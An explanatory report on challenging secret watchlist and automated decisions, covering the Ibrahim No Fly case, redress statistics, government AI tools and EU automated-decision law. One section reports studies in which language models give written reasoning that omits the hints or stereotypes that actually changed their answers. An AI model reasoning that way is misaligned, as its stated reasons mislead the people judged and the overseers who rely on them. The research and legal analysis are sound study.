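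In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List by mistake. Ibrahim was a Malaysian architect working towards a doctorate at Stanford University. Kelley meant to put her on four other lists, so that airport staff would search her more thoroughly and visa officers and the Canadian and Australian governments would have her name. The form named six lists, and agents had to tick the ones a person should not be on. Kelley instead ticked the four he wanted and left the No Fly List and one other blank.

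On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her she was off the list, and she flew the next day. But in March she could not board her flight from Malaysia to return to Stanford. The State Department had revoked her student visa on 31 January.

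In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how a visa official had a stack of pending revocations, including Ibrahim's, that contained "virtually no derogatory information." The official would have had to telephone FBI agents one by one to learn why each person was being investigated. There was no time to do this, so the official's department treated the existence of an investigation as enough reason to revoke a visa. A colleague guessed in February that Ibrahim would probably get a visa if she applied again.

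It is unclear how much of her trouble came from Kelley's mistake. Alsup wrote that bad information can spread through the government's linked databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away," and he doubted that officials had traced every copy. But the State Department might have revoked her visa even if Kelley had ticked the right boxes, because the FBI was investigating her for reasons the trial never established. Kelley had asked her about Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist group, and she belonged to a professional association called Jemaah Islah Malaysia, but Alsup declined to find that Kelley had confused the two.

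### Eight years in court

Ibrahim first tried the TSA complaints procedure that preceded DHS TRIP. Almost a year later the agency replied that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, but did not tell her whether hers were among them. By then she had sued, in January 2006. Two weeks after she filed, an official asked for her removal from every list because the FBI had closed its investigation and found no link to terrorism. The government took her off the main watchlist that September, put her back in March 2007 and took her off again in May. The court record contains no explanation for the relisting.

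She knew none of this, and the government spent years arguing that she could not sue. Alsup dismissed her federal claims in 2006 under section 46110, the statute that later obstructed Khalid, and the Ninth Circuit partly reinstated them. In 2009 he dismissed them again because she was a foreigner living abroad. The Ninth Circuit reversed that dismissal in 2012 because she had kept close ties with colleagues in the United States.

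The two sides then fought over documents. Alsup read them one by one, mostly in private, and in April 2013 he let the government withhold nearly all the classified ones. He ordered it to release most of the others and to reveal her history on the lists. On 2 May the government admitted that it had put her on the No Fly List inadvertently, but did not explain how. Her lawyers learned how on 12 September, when they questioned Kelley under oath. Kelley had not known until then either. Government lawyers had made more than two hundred objections and instructions not to answer during such questioning, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019).

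At the trial that December, the government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and never had been. It still tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that the case could not go on without evidence it had withheld as a state secret. It had earlier assured Alsup that neither side could rely on that evidence. Alsup refused to dismiss the case. Nobody used classified information at the trial, but he had to clear the courtroom at least ten times to protect other sensitive material. Ibrahim could not attend because she had no visa. Her daughter, a US citizen who was due to testify, missed her flight from Kuala Lumpur because of another government error, which officials quickly corrected.

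In January 2014 Alsup ruled that the government had denied Ibrahim due process. He ordered it to correct every database and to tell her that she was no longer on the No Fly List. But she was still on the main watchlist, because officials had put her back on it in October 2009 under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard. Five years after she won, the government had still not let her return to the United States.

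Kelley's mistake was simple, but the complaints procedure did not uncover it. The Threat Screening Center saw within about a day of Ibrahim's arrest that she did not belong on the No Fly List. But its redress staff work from existing records and do no new fieldwork, so they were unlikely to discover what Kelley had meant to tick. Ibrahim's lawyers found this out by questioning him, an opportunity Khalid never had.

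Alsup noted that revealing the error had not exposed any worthwhile source or method. He also thought the admitted mistake made this case easier than many. Ibrahim needed only to learn that a form had been filled in wrongly, while a traveller who disputes an informer's report may need to see something the government has good reason to hide.

### The bill for finding one mistake

The law firm McManis Faulkner represented Ibrahim without charging her. It hoped to recover its costs under the Equal Access to Justice Act, which generally makes the government pay a winning opponent's legal fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified." Alsup cut the fees the firm claimed by almost 90%. He disallowed fees for stages of the case at which he thought the government had acted reasonably. He also treated claims he had not needed to decide, such as discrimination, as unsuccessful.

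In January 2019, an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the fee award and told the trial judge to recalculate it. The panel held that he should have judged the government's position as a whole, and that all of Ibrahim's claims attacked the same unjustified listing. Five years after winning the case, her law firm still did not know how much it would be paid. Few travellers could afford to sue for eight years, so mistaken listings like hers may stay hidden unless lawyers can expect to recover their costs when they win.

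### Who gets off the American watchlist?

Most inquiries to DHS TRIP have nothing to do with the watchlist. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it.

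| Outcome | Inquiries | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the listing | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 30% |
| Never listed, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 | 3% |

Twenty-one people were never on the watchlist. Officials removed 88 of the other 268, or about a third. According to Just Security, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, also disclosed that roughly a third of 268 listed Americans came off the watchlist after complaining in 2022 and 2023. The matching numbers suggest that the two bodies were describing the same people, so the board's figure is probably not independent evidence.

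The one-third removal rate may overstate how often people were listed by mistake. Some of the removals probably were corrections, but others may have happened because the government's information changed, as Just Security acknowledged. GAO gives the example of someone who has broken off contact with a suspected terrorist. Officials may have been right to list that person and right to remove them later. The published totals do not separate such cases from those in which the original information was false.

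Too few people reached the later stages of the No Fly procedure to calculate a meaningful success rate. In the same 22 months, nine asked why they were on the list. Officials moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended. One person appealed to the head of TSA, who did not remove them. This may have been Khalid, since TSA made its final decision to keep him on the list in June 2022.

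GAO's figures also leave out the foreigners who make up nearly all of the watchlist. In 2019 citizens and permanent residents were less than 0.5% of the list. The list held about 1.8 million records in November 2022, up from 150,000 in 2004, according to *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a December 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. If the 2019 share was still accurate in 2022, fewer than 9,000 records were about citizens and permanent residents, and the 268 people who complained were perhaps 3% of that group, or somewhat more. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years and a record is not quite the same thing as a person.

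The committee's staff found that DHS TRIP did not tell Congress how many errors it had corrected. They also complained that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had not fully answered their document requests. CBS News quoted their conclusion that redress "can be difficult and ineffective."

### British and UN figures

The UK Ministry of Justice's annual *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers cases under the Justice and Security Act 2013 in the year to 24 June 2025. Ministers made 13 applications to use the procedure, and judges granted permission 16 times, seven of them in response to applications from earlier years. Judges revoked no permissions, but nobody asked them to, so the figures don't show how judges respond to such requests.

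They also provide little information about false accusations. Eleven of the 13 applications arose in disputes about admitting Afghans to Britain, mostly under a relocation scheme. The ministry lists every case, but usually records only whether it is ongoing, stayed or concluded. It names the losing side only once, for two wrongful arrest claims in Northern Ireland. A court dismissed those claims in 2025, nine years after the police asked to use closed material.

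The report excludes the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) because SIAC's closed hearings take place under different legislation. It therefore cannot show how often people facing deportation there have disproved secret allegations.

Every recommendation the UN Ombudsperson made up to early 2024 was accepted. This shows that governments respect the office, but not how many listings were mistaken from the start, because the list could drop someone who financed terrorism years ago and has since stopped, as well as someone whom officials had confused with another person of the same name.

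### Why a success rate can mislead

A low success rate on appeal can mean that few people were wrongly listed or that the reviewers missed most of the mistakes. If 100 people appeal against a listing and five succeed, the reviewers may have found all five mistakes, or only five out of 50. To find out, someone would have to know which of the other 95 people belonged on the list, and if the evidence is secret, hardly anyone outside government can check.

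Quiet removals make the government's record look better than it is. According to GAO, when someone who has complained to DHS TRIP also sues, the Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information that might affect the listing. It may then remove the person before a judge rules. This helps the traveller, but a count of court defeats would miss the case even if the listing had been wrong from the start. It would also miss Chebli's removal, which came without explanation soon after he sued.

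The people who never appeal, often because they don't know they are listed, matter even more. A calculation using only invented inputs illustrates how many mistakes can remain when people don't appeal.

Imagine that a government screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its system catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

- 90% of 100 is 90 correct flags.
- 0.1% of the other 999,900 is about 1,000 wrong flags.

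The system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but there are so many innocent people that they receive about eleven of every twelve flags. A flagged man therefore has about an 8% chance of being a real threat. An official who thinks he is almost certainly dangerous because the system is 99.9% accurate about innocent people has misunderstood the figure.

If a fifth of the people wrongly flagged appeal and half of those appeals succeed, there are 200 appeals and 100 corrections, and about 900 innocent people remain flagged. If a fifth of the real threats also appeal and all lose, that adds 18 appeals. The review office could then truthfully report that 46% of appeals succeed, although it has corrected only a tenth of the mistakes.

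Perfect reviewers would correct only 200 of the 1,000 mistakes, because only 200 of the people wrongly flagged appealed. Halving the rate of wrong flags would prevent 500 mistakes. With these numbers, preventing mistakes helps more people than improving appeals, although it does nothing for the 500 people still wrongly flagged.

Real watchlists may have much better or worse numbers than these. Estimating their error rate requires checking a random sample of listings, including those of people who have never complained. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to review the quality of nominations across the whole system. Justice Department inspectors had found many errors in previous reviews, according to Just Security. GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center, which passes on nominations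 linked to international terrorism, review its nominations of citizens and permanent residents every year. This was one of 24 recommendations GAO made in March 2025. By August, agencies had carried out a different one, on how quickly the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office answers redress inquiries, and none of the others.

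## What changes when the conclusion comes from an AI system?

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers could question the FBI agent who had listed her by mistake. If software had made the mistake, they would have had nobody to question under oath. But an expert might have run the software again with one input changed, which nobody could do with the agent. Governments now use AI at several points between intelligence and a decision about a person. Some of these uses are on the public record, while others are only reported in the press or guessed at.

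### Where AI already plays a part

Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments for analysts and check their drafts against the agency's professional standards, but not to do their thinking for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described the report as written with no human involvement. In Defense One's account, Ellis did not indicate that the report was about an individual.

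Intelligence analysts also use language models in classified settings to work through raw intelligence, according to 2024 press reports cited by Feldman (2026) in *The Collection Fallacy*. New Zealand's two intelligence agencies seem more cautious. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, their inspector-general, Horsley (2026), found that neither relied on AI output for decisions, and that they used AI for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. This is only partly reassuring, because an analyst may never open a message that the software has ranked as unimportant.

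The best public evidence about decisions on individuals comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes a list of its AI systems. The January 2026 list had 238 systems, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS classed 35 of those 86 as high-impact, meaning that officials use the output as a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

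One high-impact tool helps Customs and Border Protection search social media. It translates text, recognises objects in images and suggests accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that may belong to a person. An analyst then compares these suggestions with government records. DHS says in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that an officer reviews every result and that the output is never the sole basis for a decision. Other answers in the same entry give reason to read the inventory with some care. DHS answered "no" when asked whether the tool involves personal information, although one of the tool's purposes is to find people's phone numbers. It also said that the tool went into use in January 2025 but that pre-deployment testing was still in progress.

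TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool, went live in June 2026. FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) that DHS rated the tool high-impact but marked the required appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the tool could take away someone's freedom to travel. A traveller whom TSA turned away might still be able to use DHS TRIP, but would probably not know that the tool had been involved.

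Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used commercial language models to review and categorise tips from the public, according to FedScoop. From 2019 it also used Hurricane Score, a tool that rated from one to five how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*, the Department of Homeland Security would not tell the person or their lawyer the AI output. ICE had retired Hurricane Score by July 2026.

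The evidence on student visas is much weaker. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* records a March 2025 Axios report that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' posts for sympathy with Hamas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke." A trial that July showed how officials had built cases against five pro-Palestinian students. According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*, DHS staff wrote dossiers that repeated unvetted allegations from outside groups. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* reported that the government relied on tips from two pro-Israel groups. Neither account settles whether AI had any role, but the dossiers do show that people can put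 unreliable accusations in a file without its help.

The existence of a tool does not prove that officials use it to judge travellers either. Customs and Border Protection told 404 Media that it did not use two of its social media tools, Dataminr and Onyx, for vetting or for travel applications (*The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*). *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student article on surveillance law, only infers that a change in American procedures for searching intercepts is "likely" centred on AI.

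### The sentence from the wrong speaker

An invented case shows how such a process could go wrong. Nadia has a ticket to visit an aunt abroad. An intelligence agency suspects a man named Yusuf of raising money for a militant group, and it has intercepted her family's Arabic group chat as part of watching him. Her brother Omar writes, "I'll take the money to Yusuf on Thursday." Nadia answers, "No. Stay away from him."

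When Nadia replies to a message, the app displays that message above her reply, and in the agency's copy both lines appear under her name. A language model translates and summarises three months of the chat. The summary includes the line "Nadia offers to deliver money to Yusuf." An official reads the summary but not the messages, and stops her from boarding. The messages are classified because disclosing them would warn Yusuf that the agency can read his contacts' chats.

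The agency's letter to Nadia mentions only concerns about terrorist financing. If she knew those two lines were the problem, she could prove her innocence with her own phone, although doing so would incriminate her brother.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the US government collect foreigners' communications abroad without a court order for each target, and search them to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. The provision lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance can continue for up to a year under existing court orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). None of these sources documents a case in which an AI summary of an intercept kept someone off an aircraft, and secrecy would make such a case hard to discover.

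The decision to stop Nadia could have gone wrong at six points. A judge who reads the secret file can already check a good deal at each of them.

| What can be wrong | How it could affect Nadia | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| The source record | The intercept is missing some messages | Gaps and contradictions in the originals |
| The match to a person | Someone else uses the phone registered to her | Names, numbers and dates of birth, though a face match also requires the system's error rate |
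| The translation or summary | The model attributes Omar's sentence to her | The whole error, if the file includes the messages and the judge has an interpreter |
| The inference | She did offer Yusuf money, but to repay a loan | Whether the facts support the conclusion, unless the conclusion is only a score |
| The threshold | The agency stops anyone who scores above 70, and she scores 71 | Whether the law's standard is met, but not why the agency chose 70 unless it explains |
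| The official's reliance | The official never opens the messages | What the official read, if the judge asks |

Human analysts make all these mistakes too, and Noël's review of the case against Brar shows that a judge can look for them in a partly secret file. But much depends on what the government puts in the file, as it did in Khalid's case. If the official in Nadia's case relied on the summary, the government could argue that the summary is the record. If the judge asked only whether a reasonable official could have believed the summary, the judge would find a clear, specific sentence and no reason to doubt it. Judges following *Kadi II* would be more likely to ask for the messages, because under that ruling the authority has to prove its reasons.

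The threshold is harder for a court to examine. Lawyers know how to argue about reasonable suspicion, but a threshold of 70 is a technical choice that a contractor may have made years earlier. It also determines how many innocent people the system flags, which a judge cannot see from one traveller's file.

### One mistake in thousands of files

An analyst who misreads a quoted reply makes one mistake. But if the agency's software always attributes quoted text to the person replying, anyone who has quoted a suspect to argue with them may have the suspect's words recorded as their own. Most of these errors would never reach a judge, and judges who hear appeals one at a time could treat each error they see as an isolated slip.

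Even without AI, automated matches can quickly lead to action against many people, as they did in 2025. ICE ran a number of foreign students through a national crime database and sent the matches to the State Department. A government lawyer explained at the *Patel v. Lyons* evidentiary hearing (2025) that the department then asked ICE to terminate some of those students' records in the system that tracks foreign students, and that ICE did so. The judge summarized the correspondence as one email listing the people and another saying "get rid of them all."

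Repetition also makes agreement less informative. If two analysts read Nadia's chat independently and both conclude that she offered the money, that is some evidence that she did. If two agencies give the same badly labelled copy of the chat to the same model, they will probably get the same wrong answer, and each may take the other's result as confirmation. But once somebody notices the labelling problem, the agency can search for every affected file and correct them together, which it could not do with an analyst's habit of misreading.

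Khalid and Brar each waited more than three years for a ruling. An agency might replace its AI model several times in that period, for reasons unrelated to any traveller. Early in 2026, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the AI company Anthropic's products after it refused to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Defense One reported. Anthropic challenged the move in court. An agency that had used one of those models to summarise a traveller's messages could reproduce the summary only if it had kept access to the model.

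Replacing a model does not correct the decisions officials made with the old one. Someone ICE kept under stricter supervision because of a Hurricane Score may still want to contest the score now that the tool is gone. An expert would need the same version of the software and the data ICE entered at the time to reproduce the score.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps may not be what led to the answer, though they seem useful to someone contesting a decision, who would usually have no such record of a human analyst's thoughts. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that in legal work a model can produce plausible reasoning that hides a bias it learned in training.

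Researchers can test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint has probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) discusses several such tests, including one by Chen and colleagues in 2025. Chen's team used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

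In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested something closer to judging people. They gave two models short, ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups and asked which person had done something wrong. They added weak evidence against one person, then switched it to the other. The models sometimes blamed the same person both times, in line with a stereotype. Their explanations relied on the evidence when it supported the answer and disregarded it when it did not, and they did not mention the stereotype.

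Both experiments used old models, and the percentages may be quite different for the models agencies use today. But a more recent paper, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), describes the same failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same. It also distinguishes whether a chain of thought contains enough information to justify the answer from whether the model used that information to reach it, since a model may reach an answer without using the justification it wrote.

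A summary of reasons can mislead the person judged if officials write it from the model's own explanation. Suppose a second model scores Nadia as high-risk and gives the money as its reason, when what really raised her score was a stay in a particular town. Officials tell her about the money, and she proves that her brother wrote the sentence about it. If they then remove that sentence and score her again, she may still come out as high-risk, even though she fully answered the accusation, because nobody told her about the town.

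*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, cites research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model working through a complicated financial trail may depend on its written reasoning, while one that can guess a risk level from a name and a destination doesn't need it. The paper also cites work showing that a model can keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A result on exam questions is therefore only a rough guide to how a model will behave with intercepted messages.

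People also give reasons that are not their real ones, and an official who dislikes a traveller's politics is unlikely to write that down. But a lawyer can ask the official about other cases, and a judge can watch the official answer. Asking a language model to explain itself again only produces more text that may not be faithful to how it reached its conclusion. Even a faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning. For example, a model might correctly report that it relied on an offer of money from Nadia, when she never made one.

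### Running it again

An agency can rerun a model under the original conditions with one thing changed and see whether the conclusion changes. It cannot do this with an analyst, because an analyst who has already decided that Nadia is dangerous cannot forget the sentence and read the chat afresh. The agency can give the model the chat again with Omar's name on his own sentence, and nothing from the first run will affect the second unless the agency includes it.

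*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with their own statements, and describes a way to test the reasons they give. The researcher changes the factors that the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implied. In the example of Nadia's risk score, removing the sentence about money would show that it had not been decisive.

A single rerun may mislead, because language models can produce different summaries of the same text. A careful tester would run each version many times. If, for example, the false line about Nadia appeared in 90 of 100 summaries of the agency's copy, and in none of 100 after the tester corrected the labels, the wrong labels would almost certainly be the cause. This test is practical if the agency has kept the model, its instructions, its settings and the exact messages it processed. Those records would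 be better evidence than Kelley's testimony, because he did not know he had made a mistake.

But the tester has to know what to change. Nadia would suggest checking who wrote the sentence about the money, but she does not know that the agency has that sentence. A tester who has never heard of Omar might vary Nadia's nationality, age and destination and find nothing wrong. In her case, someone who reads Arabic could open the chat, which would be quicker than any experiment.

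### Deeks's double black box

Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, argues that AI worsens an old accountability problem. Secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public, which relies on Congress, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general to examine them. If those decisions depend on AI systems that are hard to understand, these overseers may be unable to judge the decisions even with access to the secrets. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, gives some of Deeks's examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially one that a contractor trained. Legislators may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know there is anything to investigate.

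Deeks looks mainly to Congress for a solution. She proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, an expert oversight board, and a law that would restrict high-risk uses and require agencies to report them. She also wants agencies to explain publicly why they use AI and how they guard against biased data.

Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, agrees about the problem but doubts some of the proposed remedies. Existing reporting laws cover events that someone can identify, such as a covert operation, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce countless outputs. Legislators might lack the expertise to assess what they received. Deeks expects the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to ask about training data and error rates, but Patel thinks Congress may have to require that. Patel is more hopeful about disclosure.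 The government has published redacted rulings about surveillance programmes it had long kept secret, which suggests that it could reveal more about its AI systems than people assume. A year later, in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argued that language models were eroding the rules that protect Americans from such surveillance.

Even the agency may be unable to inspect the model. Feldman blames this partly on privacy rules. Guidance from November 2024 requires an intelligence agency that trains a model on Americans' personal data to follow rules about storing, searching and sharing records. Those rules make little sense for a model, which does not store its training data as separate records. Feldman predicts that cautious agencies will therefore stop adapting models themselves and buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect. He may be overstating the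 effect, since he also describes Defense Llama, a model already in use on classified networks, which a contractor adapted using military doctrine and humanitarian law. But a model for vetting travellers would be more useful if it learned from travellers' records, which the guidance covers.

Independent inspectors can at least examine what is kept secret from the person judged. Horsley examined the New Zealand agencies' systems and found some gaps in how they documented risks, although he had to leave the technical details out of his public summary. Canada's intelligence review agency, NSIRA, which has a legal right to see information that government departments hold, began a similar inquiry with its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Inspectors could discover that a system mislabels quoted messages, which would help Nadia and everyone else with the same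 error in their file, but they do not normally reopen individual refusals.

Deeks's two problems do not always arise together. In Nadia's case, only secrecy hides the mistake about the money. Anyone who is allowed to read the messages, and does so, can see that Omar wrote the sentence without understanding how a language model works.

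## What rights to contest AI decisions exist, and do they survive secrecy?

If Nadia lived in the European Union, she could do more about a refused loan than about a refused flight. A lender that used software to refuse her would owe her an explanation. If the lender claimed that the explanation was a trade secret, it would have to show it to a regulator or a court. Most laws that give people such rights make exceptions for national security. Legislators have recently delayed or rewritten several of these laws.

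### When a score counts as a decision

Two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter most. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and, if it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved." Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, and can give their side and contest the result, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

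The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an official who glances at a score and signs the refusal has technically made the decision. EU regulators wrote in their guidelines that "a token review" does not count as human involvement. But companies could still split the work so that one produces the score and another acts on it.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the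 applicant might get no explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the lender would not know how the score worked.

Khalid faced a similar gap when TSA relied on the Threat Screening Center's recommendation and no court reviewed the Center's decision. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, an automated recommendation that officials routinely follow could itself be open to challenge. But the ruling was about a numerical score, so a court would have to extend it to cover a written summary like the one about Nadia.

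Regulators do enforce Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that it was the second-largest fine under EU privacy law. Uber has appealed. The fine may deter other companies, but it does not compensate the drivers for lost income.

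The European Commission proposed changes to both articles in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, restated the restriction in its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), but made the contract exception easier to use. Under that exception, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

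The same draft would let organisations refuse access requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure." This is worrying because someone contesting a decision may well want the data for a lawsuit. A court could read the phrase as covering only sabotage, but an organisation might still use it to refuse an awkward request and defend the refusal later. None of this is law yet. The Council announced its position in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations cannot start until Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

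### Secrets that belong to a company

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, to explain it. The information it supplied suggested that the customer's credit was good, which did not fit the refusal. The customer therefore needed a way to check the explanation.

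The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. A complicated formula is not enough. The company could instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result, although such explanations have limits. If it claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person should see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a business secret was at stake. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May of the same year and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

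The customer may still never see the secret part, which a judge may read privately, as in an American No Fly appeal. But the judge starts from the customer's right to an explanation, and the company has to justify withholding each piece of information.

American teachers have challenged a secret model without relying on any law about AI. From about 2011, the Houston school district used scores from EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS, to judge how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers who scored badly. Teachers could not check their own scores because SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets. The district did not check the scores either, and the teachers' union sued.

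In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the federal court for southern Texas let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He noted that a typing mistake or a bug could make a teacher's score wrong. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's. So even a teacher who managed to prove an error might not get it corrected.

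Smith wrote that if a public agency makes important employment decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." He did not order SAS to publish its code. This remedy is close to the disclose-or-withdraw rule that European and Canadian courts apply to secret evidence. The district settled later that year without having lost at trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

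The rule does not always protect people, even when they face prison rather than the loss of a job. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, before sending Eric Loomis to prison. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, although neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program weighed its factors. The court thought that written warnings about the program's limits, together with the judge's other reasons for the sentence, gave enough protection. The warnings were meant to make judges careful with such scores, but they gave Loomis no way to show that his was wrong.

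*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compares the outcomes of 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries with how much evidence the challengers obtained. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, while those with none won one of 11. Seventeen of the 28 cases without access were unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 with access, so disputes about evidence may slow cases down.

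Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that access helps challengers win. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to keep fighting for documents. Stewart also classified the cases himself. He counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably had better cases to begin with. None of his seven subject areas was national security, where courts are least likely to order disclosure.

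### Newer laws, most of them not yet working

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Law | What the person is owed | Who reviews the decision | What happens when the evidence is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Notice that decisions are automated, and the logic involved | A human at the organisation in many cases, then a regulator or court | A regulator or court weighs trade secrets, but national security falls outside the law |
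| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody under Article 86 itself, though people can complain to a regulator | Other laws can restrict the right, and the Act excludes purely national security uses |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision and a chance to respond | A human at the organisation, then the regulator or a court | A minister can certify that national security requires an exemption |
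| US memorandum M-25-21 | No general notice of an adverse decision | Agency staff, where an appeal is appropriate | National security systems are outside the memorandum |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, a plain-language explanation and a chance to correct data | A human reviewer | State law does not control federal watchlists |

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its list of high-risk uses includes some tools that police and border agencies use to assess people. Article 86, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any decision an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" if the decision has serious enough effects. It could therefore apply when an official makes the final decision, a situation that Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't cover.

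But Article 86 gives people only an explanation, not a new decision. They can complain to the authority that supervises AI products, which must take complaints into account in its monitoring but need not rule on each case. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the authority's documents. These documents might help them find a fault affecting thousands of people, such as the mislabelled quotations in Nadia's chat.

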